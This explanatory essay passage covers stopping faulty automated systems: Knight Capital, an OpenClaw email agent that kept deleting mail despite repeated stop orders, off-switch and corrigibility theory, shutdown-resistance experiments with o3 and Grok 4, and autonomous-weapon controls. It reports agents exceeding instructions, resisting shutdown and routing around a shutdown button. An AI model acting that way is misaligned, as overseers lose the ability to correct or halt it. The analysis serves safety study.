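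Decision time runs from the alarm to the decision to stop the system, and stopping time runs from that decision until the harm ends. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, probably largely because it was slow to decide to stop. Knight settled with the SEC, the US securities regulator, without admitting or denying the findings in the settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

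One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated the old function.

When the market opened, orders carrying this flag activated the old function on the eighth server. That function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, because Knight had moved the share-counting routine in 2005 without retesting the function. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

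The average harm was 460/45, or about $10.2 million a minute.

| When the trading stops | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| After 45 minutes, as it did | $460 million |
| After 10 minutes | $102 million |
| After 2 minutes | $20 million |
| Before the market opens | None |

The middle rows are rough estimates, because the loss did not build up evenly. It depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares, and large positions are usually more expensive to unwind than small ones. An early stop might therefore have saved more than the amounts in the table.

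The order does not divide the 45 minutes into detection, decision and stopping. But senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, so detection probably took only a small part of that time.

Knight's staff could have detected the fault even earlier. Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

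Once trading began, several things kept staff from stopping it sooner:

- The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from.
- The monitoring tool showed positions but not their limits, raised no alarms, and became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy.
- Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so the technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading.
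- One attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and these began to run the old function too.

The failed repair shows the danger of undoing a change before anyone knows what caused the problem. Disconnecting the program first would have cost Knight some business, but it would have given the team time to look for the cause.

An automatic limit could have acted much faster than any person. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting shares bought and shares sold short. They grew by an average of $148 million a minute, enough to pass the limit in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

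The SEC also criticises how Knight responded to earlier incidents. In October 2011 a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Asking an agent to stop

Knight's staff did not decide to disconnect in time. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, decided within minutes to stop her agent, but telling it to stop had no effect.

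The best source is Yue's own account, which Willison (2026) reproduces with a description of her screenshot. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent with access to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

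At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

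A message in the conversation is a request, which works only if the software delivers it to the model in time, the model gives it priority over the current task, and the model's next action follows it. Yue's account does not show which of these failed. Killing the processes stopped the system from outside, regardless of how the model interpreted her messages.

A good remote stop would have let her do the same from her phone. She could also have withdrawn the agent's access to the mailbox, provided the mail service checks permission for every request.

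Her instruction to wait had the same weakness as her messages, because it existed only as text in the agent's context. Read-only access would have let the agent make suggestions but not delete anything. A limit of, say, 20 deletions a day, enforced by software the agent can't change, would have allowed some useful work and kept the loss to 20 emails.

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that approving individual commands would not solve the whole problem, since a series of plausible steps can still lead to an outcome nobody wanted. A limit on the total addresses this directly because it applies to all the steps combined.

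### How often to check a run

People can also check a run at fixed intervals without waiting for an alarm. Frequent checks take time, but errors do more damage the longer they go unnoticed.

Let c be the time one check takes, λ the number of unnoticed errors per hour of running, and L the hours of rework caused by each hour that an error goes unnoticed. With a check every T hours, checking costs c/T per hour of running. An error is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, and errors cost λLT/2 per hour of running. The total is

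c/T + λLT/2.

It is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λL/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λL)).

If a check takes 5 minutes, or 1/12 of an hour, with 0.02 unnoticed errors an hour and 2 hours of rework per hour unnoticed, then

T = √((2/12)/(0.02 × 2)) = √4.17 ≈ 2.04 hours.

| Interval between checks | Checking, minutes per hour of running | Rework, minutes per hour of running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
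| 30 minutes | 10.0 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 1 hour | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 hours | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 4 hours | 1.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 8 hours | 0.6 | 9.6 | 10.2 |

Checking twice as often as necessary, or half as often, raises the total by only about a quarter. This tolerance is useful because hardly anyone knows the error rate λ precisely. Even if the true rate is four times the estimate, the best interval between checks is only halved.

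The formula assumes that errors start at a constant rate, that they are rare enough for two seldom to fall between the same checks, and that rework grows in proportion to the time unnoticed. It also assumes that every check finds every error. If a check finds an existing error with probability p, and repeated checks are independent, the best interval becomes

T = √(2cp/(λL(2 − p))).

In the programming study described earlier, people fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. With p = 28/71, the interval between checks falls from two hours to about one. The interval should probably be even shorter if errors cause further errors. But if a reviewer who misses a defect once is likely to miss it again, more frequent checks by the same person will help less than the formula predicts.

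No interval protects against harm that happens all at once, such as a deletion without a backup.

### The off-switch game

An agent that can run commands on a computer might also be able to disable the program meant to stop it. Theorists have therefore asked when a system would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims only to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the human veto it.

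Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts without permission, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

A faultless human allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so proposing it yields

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot gains 6 by leaving its switch alone, which equals the expected loss that the veto prevents. It doesn't need to value obedience for its own sake to have this incentive, because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks.

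If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring falls to

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e.

If e is the human's error rate, deferring is better than acting as long as 7 − 13e is greater than 1, so the human can be wrong up to 46 per cent of the time. But this limit falls rapidly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
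|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any rate above zero |

The result in the last row is general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's preferences will always defer to the human only if the human never errs. Not deferring can be desirable. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

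The type of human error also matters. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. If such people also approved every good action, deferring to them would be worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.864 × 20, or about 1.8. The robot would still have an incentive to defer rather than act alone, since they would rarely block its actions, but the human would get only 1.8 of a possible 7.

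Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one with too little confidence gets little done. A designer therefore cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible.

Later work weakens the result in other ways. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the AI and the human each see only part of the situation, the AI may have a reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational. Giving the human more information does not always help. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it what people want.

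### A system that is confidently wrong

The most serious problem is that people need the switch most when the system's own estimate is wrong. Suppose the action is harmful, and a human who errs 5 per cent of the time orders a stop. A robot that initially put the probability that the action was good at 70 per cent would lower it to 11 per cent by Bayes' rule. The action's expected value would then be −16.7, so the robot would stop.

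A robot that started with an estimate of 99.9 per cent would lower it only to 98 per cent. The expected value would still be +9.4, so the robot would have a reason to continue and to treat the order as a human mistake. If it started at 100 per cent, no number of orders would change its estimate.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can produce such a robot. In one example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate the −50 as +54.

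The faulty robot then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because an order to shut down does not change its calculation. It loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, or 2.5 per game on average. No game can earn more than 2, so the average result is negative.

Carey then changes the robot so that it always shuts down on command, without calculating whether it should. The human orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys. In nine cases out of ten this earns 1, and in the other it earns 0, for an average of 0.9. Carey concludes that it is safer to rely on one small, verified shutdown module than on the correctness of everything the robot believes about human preferences.

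The module works only if the robot can't avoid it. When Carey adds a route to the risky outcome that bypasses the button, the faulty robot takes it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes a healthy robot shut itself down too. Another idea is to make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the robot expected from continuing, so that it has no reason to resist. But then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button, such as being able to reuse its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

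### Corrigibility

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction. Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky introduced the term in 2015. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises their conditions. The agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and it must not prevent anyone from pressing the button or cause them to press it. It must also ensure that any agents it creates are corrigible, and otherwise pursue its goal.

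These conditions are hard to combine, because most goals give an agent a preference about whether it stays on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes this precise. Under six assumptions, an agent will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects while switched on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects while switched off. One assumption is that the agent cares about interfering with the button only for its effects.

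Thorstad objects that a shutdown request changes the situation, because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful and because an agent that respects human wishes would care whether it obeyed. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

This reply relies on much the same premises as the off-switch game. The agent must either learn from the request or care about it, and Carey's robot with the sign error does neither. However, Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe is hard to shut down, and he is right that the theorem does not establish this without further assumptions about the agent's beliefs and goals.

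In experiments, some models have avoided being shut down, but explicit instructions reduced or eliminated this behaviour. Thorstad discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When instructed to allow it, o3 still avoided it in 2 per cent of trials and Grok 4 in 72 per cent, while GPT-5 never did. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In a later test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

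Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a danger to humanity, because the task was harmless and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The evidence still matters to anyone deciding whether to leave an agent running, because if an agent evades one stop in 50, its operator needs another way to stop it. The models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

Other researchers try to build corrigibility into an agent's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can satisfy all of the 2015 conditions in every situation where the agent can tamper with its reward. It therefore uses several rewards, ranked by priority. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The basic method covers every condition except the one on new agents, which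 needs an extension.

Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths. It would still try to do well within a run of any given length, but would have no reason to resist shutdown to prolong the run. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents based on this idea to collect coins on a grid, and the agents learned to do nearly as well as possible for each length of game.

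Thorstad objects that such an agent may pass up useful chances to run longer. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five and brings more coins within reach. The trained agent presses the button only about half the time, no matter how many coins the longer game offers. A patrol vehicle built on this principle might have no reason to recharge its battery if the only benefit were a longer patrol.

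Researchers also disagree about what ordinary training produces. Paul Christiano argues that an agent trained to defer would tend to become more corrigible, because it would help people correct its remaining faults. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures instead that trained agents usually end up with settled goals rather than useful uncertainty about them, but concedes that no result decides the question.

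An operator doesn't have to depend on the answer if the system can't interfere with the switch. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which almost certainly doesn't know that people can turn it off and couldn't stop them. A modern language-model agent does know that people can end a process, so it must be unable to interfere with its switch, just as it must be unable to interfere with its monitor.

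## Applying this to weapons

Knight Capital lost about $10 million for each minute that its faulty program kept trading. When a weapon selects the wrong targets, each further minute can kill more people, and nobody can undo a shot. The people who write the rules for such weapons have to decide which errors the weapon must detect by itself and which they can leave to an operator.

### How much harm before somebody stops it

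*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict how it will behave where people use it and the ability to correct it when it behaves differently. The damage a malfunctioning system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long the malfunction goes uncorrected.

That time depends on the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person to approve each engagement (a human "in the loop"). A supervised weapon continues unless a person intervenes ("on the loop"). With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can see what it is doing and intervene soon enough ("out of the loop"). At worst, Scharre argues, such a weapon could keep engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may have the same fault, so large numbers of them could attack friendly forces simultaneously.

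Suppose that a launcher carries 12 missiles and fires one every 30 seconds. A software fault makes it classify friendly trucks as enemy vehicles. There are plenty of trucks in range and every missile hits one. If an operator stops the launcher t seconds after the first shot, the number of trucks hit is

1 + t/30, rounded down, with a maximum of 12.

| Operator's role | Trucks hit |
|---|---|
| Approves each shot and recognises every wrong target | 0 |
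| Approves each shot but lets half of the wrong ones through | about 1 on average |
| Approves each shot but lets 86% of the wrong ones through | about 5 on average |
| Watches, and stops the launcher after 100 seconds | 4 |
| Watches, and stops the launcher after 200 seconds | 7 |
| Cannot intervene | 12, within five and a half minutes |

The averages assume that the operator shuts the launcher down after refusing one shot. Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw. Soldiers at a launcher may do much better or worse than paid testers, but an operator who approved wrong targets at that rate would do more harm if each shot needed approval than by watching the launcher and stopping it after 100 seconds. Scharre accepts that people make mistakes too, but he claims that requiring approval creates a natural point at which to halt. That holds only if the person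 can recognise a wrong target.

Suppose there are 20 such launchers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the fault on a given mission, and nobody can intervene. The average harm is 20 × 0.001 × 12 = 0.24 trucks per mission, whether the launchers develop the fault independently or share it. But if they share it, all 20 malfunction together on one mission in 1,000 and can hit 240 trucks, whereas with independent faults even two or more malfunction together on only about one mission in 5,300.

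An operator who can stop all 20 launchers with one command after 100 seconds limits the harm to 80 trucks. Stopping them one at a time, at ten-second intervals, raises the total to about 140. Launchers that can share a fault therefore need a single stop command, although a command that disables every launcher is also an attractive target for an enemy.

Magazine size is the only limit in this example that works without a monitor or an operator. Loading four missiles instead of 12 limits the harm to four trucks per launcher, but it also leaves each launcher fewer missiles to use against a real attack.

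Scharre assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions and asks what happens when it doesn't. He thinks that testing and training can make failures in a complex system rarer but can't eliminate them, and that a failure is inevitable over a long enough period. If each mission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 missions is 63 per cent.

Scharre's 2016 statement that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist" is less true now. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator. The description relies on Ukrainian intelligence, and an outsider can rarely tell from a strike whether a person chose the target.

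### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18C mentioned earlier. The Army asked its research laboratory to find out how people and automation had contributed to the incidents. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who led that work, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) recounts both incidents and the conclusions of the Army's board of inquiry.

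Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few other objects it could hit, but Patriot works in much more crowded airspace. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first instructions told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds in 1991 and the Army came to rely on it.

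| | British Tornado | US Navy F/A-18C |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars | A ballistic missile |
| What was really there | A friendly aircraft | No missile, only a false track from radio interference, and a friendly aircraft |
| State of the launchers | Able to fire | On standby, then returned to ready |
| What people did | Engaged in self-defence, as the rules allowed | Ordered the launchers to ready, which caused one to fire |

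The crews had to judge a radar track that the computer had already labelled. Hawley doubts that the crew who shot down the F/A-18C knew for certain what they had hit. They had fired at a supposed ballistic missile. The interceptor carries its own radar seeker, which searched for the missile near the end of the interceptor's flight. There was no ballistic missile, so the seeker found the aircraft instead.

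After the Tornado incident, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard, apparently so that somebody could take a second look before a shot. When the false ballistic missile appeared, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

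The safeguard failed because the same action made the launchers ready and allowed the missile to fire. The director understood "ready" to mean that the launchers could fire if somebody decided to, but in the computer's logic the decision had already been made and only the standby setting was preventing a launch. A better override would have used one command to prepare the launcher and another to release the missile.

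The Army's board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight. He argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, in units where people overestimated the system's reliability.

Hawley's account is personal, and he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in this explanation. But the two views conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence that the track was false may have existed while nobody had the time or training to put it together. By his count, the shootdowns were two of only 11 engagements, so they are also hard to treat as rare lapses by individuals.

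Patriot might have caught the second error. A ballistic missile and a fighter aircraft fly at very different speeds, so the interceptor's seeker could in principle have compared its target's speed with that of the original track and turned away if they disagreed. This is the residual test described earlier, applied in the last seconds before impact. The seeker is a fairly independent source because interference with the ground radar need not affect it. But the check would have to be very reliable, since a false alarm would let a real missile through.

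After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but a ballistic missile can hit before permission is given. Patriot fired no more missiles during the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested.

An Army general described the crews' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that it's unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably under these conditions, because they can neither stay alert nor keep track of the situation for that long. He writes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

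For roughly 20 years, Patriot and similar systems had to operate under "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the term, and developers claimed to meet the requirement even when human control meant little more than having somebody at the console. After 2003, the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen their training.

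### What the Pentagon's directive presupposes

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023), but it sets requirements for design, testing and approval.

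The requirement closest to self-monitoring is that testing and training must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete engagements within time, area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

A weapon can comply with this rule only if it can detect that it has exceeded a limit or is about to. The directive does not specify how the weapon should detect this. The table lists the information it would need.

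| Limit | What the weapon must know | How it could be wrong without noticing | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How long ago the order or launch was | Its clock is slow, or a restart has reset it | A second clock, or the amount of fuel used |
| Area | Its own position and the target's | An enemy imitates satellite signals to shift its position | A camera that matches the ground with a stored map |
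| Kind of target | Whether the object matches the order | Its software misclassifies the object | A different type of sensor, or the object's identification signal |
| Operator's intention | Whether the order still applies | The situation has changed since launch | A message from the operator |

The first row is the Dhahran clock problem, where the fault was in the measurement that the weapon would use to enforce a time limit. The weapon has no good onboard source for the last row. If the link is down, it can only operate on the assumption that its order still applies, and that assumption becomes less safe with time.

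Just Security's article gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the formation has split up to seek cover, and it is unclear whether they may now search for the individual tanks. At 40 km/h, a tank can travel about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 560 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area would be only 35 square kilometres. An operator who wants the drones to attack only that formation should therefore set a maximum age for the sighting as well as a boundary on the map, both of which software can test.

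The rule also has a gap because it limits the time and area of each engagement but not the number of engagements. A weapon that mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy vehicle can complete the engagement within both limits and then begin the next one. Scharre's malfunctioning weapon could empty its magazine this way. Other provisions address this risk by requiring the design to account for risks to non-targets and to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. But a limit on the number of engagements before an operator has to renew permission would address it more directly.

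The rule also doesn't cover a weapon that can't determine whether it is within its limits. If it has lost track of its position, for example, a strict reading would treat it as unable to complete the engagement within the area, so it must stop. A looser reading would let it continue until it detects a violation. For an irreversible action such as firing, the earlier principle of treating "unknown" as "no" supports the strict reading.

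The directive also relies on operators. Their displays must show the weapon's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For an operator-supervised weapon, operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive doesn't quantify those levels. In the launcher example, if hitting a second truck would be unacceptable, the operator has less than 30 seconds after the first shot to recognise the error and stop the launcher.

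Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before use. One exception covers supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Patriot in automatic mode appears to qualify, although Hawley considers its supervision unreliable. The exception makes military sense because an incoming missile leaves no time for deliberation. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and operator controls.

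For weapons that do go through the senior review, officials must also verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" to find changes in the environment, the input data or the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. This is monitoring by an organisation over months, not by the weapon during an engagement. Such a regime could have shown the Army that crews were running Patriot for days at a time. The public can't judge how well the reviews work, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

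The directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under the "governable" principle, AI capabilities must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it must be possible to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The detection requirement demands broader self-monitoring than the engagement rule, because it isn't confined to time, area and similar limits. Deactivation doesn't help with silent failures, because somebody has to be able to see the unintended behaviour first.

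The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for other states to adopt similar safeguards. It is not legally binding, and each state decides how good the detection has to be.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. News coverage up to the start of December contains no sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it, but the 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy.

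The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A revision that follows this definition would have to keep some form of monitoring and override, but the definition covers monitoring by people as well as by the weapon.

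The memorandum also prohibits any company or adversary from having the capability to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that this followed a dispute in which the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

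A military has good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off its weapons during a war. But the supplier may be the first to learn that a model has a dangerous fault, perhaps from other customers. If the supplier can't disable the model, the military needs a fast way to receive the warning and stop every weapon that uses the model.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He also warned that an adversary might trigger friendly fire by manipulating weapons that the military had deployed too hastily.

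CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This matters for monitoring because such software can send the same wrong target to many drones. Each drone could check its clock, position and fuel, find nothing wrong, and still attack the wrong building. Only a check on the shared software or an independent look at the target would catch the error.

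Written requirements also depend on the people who carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that investigated the Dhahran failure under its former name, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. Three didn't know whether anybody would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages this.

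Ten officials are too few to represent the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, if a project postpones the question, its system may end up without the sensors or records a monitor needs. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about these guidelines had permission to hire ten people, but only three of the posts were filled in February.

### The negotiations in Geneva

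Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to the Turkish news site Anews, the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

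The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a mandate to negotiate one immediately.

The experts can build on a report they adopted by consensus in 2023. In it, they accepted that people need control over such weapons to comply with international law. They also recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon may engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Some states have proposed mechanisms that make a weapon deactivate or destroy itself.

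These limits resemble those in the Pentagon's directive but usefully add a limit on scale. This could cap the number of engagements, which would stop a weapon from attacking one wrong target after another. A self-deactivation mechanism ends the weapon's permission to operate after a set time, so it works even if the weapon never detects its error, provided that the timer doesn't share the weapon's faults.

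Some states, including Russia and for many years the United States, have argued against a new treaty. They say that existing law is sufficient because it already requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, whatever weapon they use, and that a new treaty might ban weapons that could make strikes more precise. States also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Just Security's article notes that some weapons can operate with full autonomy and only military doctrine requires a person to approve each attack, so a ban based on technical capability would affect different weapons from a ban based on use.

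On this view, the commander stays responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful, and so has to know when the weapon's assessments are unreliable. Existing law sets no standard for how soon the weapon must detect a fault or how it must report one, so each state would have to set its own standard and check that the weapon meets it in legal reviews and tests.

Some states and organisations want binding limits on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for states to negotiate an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants it to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

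A ban on unpredictable weapons would require a state to show that it can predict a weapon's behaviour, which is the first of Scharre's two abilities. In practice, the state would have to define an operating envelope and show that the weapon either stays inside it or detects when it has left. This would be particularly difficult for a weapon whose software keeps learning in the field, because it may no longer behave like the version engineers tested.

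A ban on targeting people would leave much of the friendly-fire problem unsolved. Patriot targets missiles and aircraft, so it would probably fall under the restrictions rather than the ban, even though the aircraft it shot down in 2003 were crewed. For such systems, the details of the restrictions, such as how long a weapon may operate between checks, would matter more than the prohibitions.

A binding rule would also need verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a weapon's software enforces a limit of 20 minutes or 20 hours. Tamper-resistant records could provide evidence after an incident, if states agreed to share them.

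### When an enemy controls the link

The main military objection to human control is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, so a weapon that stops whenever it loses the link is easy to stop. Manufacturers and armies already design for this. Just Security's article describes Switchblade 600 drones that can pursue a chosen target after losing the connection, and Ukrainian drones that used onboard software to finish their attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 after losing their pilots' signal. In both cases a person had already selected the target or group of targets, so losing the link mainly removed the ability to call off the attack.

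Under the directive, a weapon that can't reach its operator because the link is jammed may continue while it stays within its limits. If it exceeds them, it must terminate the engagement, which is a significant drawback.

How cautious the weapon should be depends on why the link failed. Suppose that the launcher with 12 missiles now defends a base, and that an attack would consist of six missiles, each of which the launcher could intercept with one shot. Let a be the probability that an attack is under way when the link goes down, and f the probability that the launcher has a fault that would make it fire at friendly targets. On average, the launcher misses 6a interceptions if it stops, and fires 12f shots at friendly targets if it continues without a limit. With a limit of four shots, it misses 2a interceptions and fires 4f shots at friendly targets.

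The table uses a fault probability of 1 in 1,000 and treats a missed interception and a wrong shot as equally bad.

| Rule while the link is down | Expected harm in war (a = 30%) | Expected harm in peacetime (a = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.8 | 0.0006 |
| Continue for up to four shots | 0.604 | 0.0042 |
| Continue without a limit | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Stopping is 150 times as harmful as continuing in war, when an enemy is likely to jam the link just before attacking, but continuing is 20 times as harmful as stopping in peacetime, when most links fail for ordinary reasons. So the military objection is strong for a defensive weapon under attack, but it doesn't justify the same setting everywhere. An attack drone with no urgent threat to intercept usually loses much less by stopping.

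The four-shot limit is never the best choice in the table, but it caps the harm if the estimate of a or f is badly wrong. A commander could also choose the rule before each mission, but then the weapon must store the current rule and the crew must know which one it is. In the second Patriot shootdown, the tactical director apparently didn't have the batteries' automatic mode in mind.

An enemy can use decoys, jamming or false satellite signals to trigger a weapon's self-monitoring alarms at will. The false-alarm rates calculated earlier don't account for this, because they assume that readings vary at random. If every alarm shuts the weapon down, the enemy can disable it remotely.

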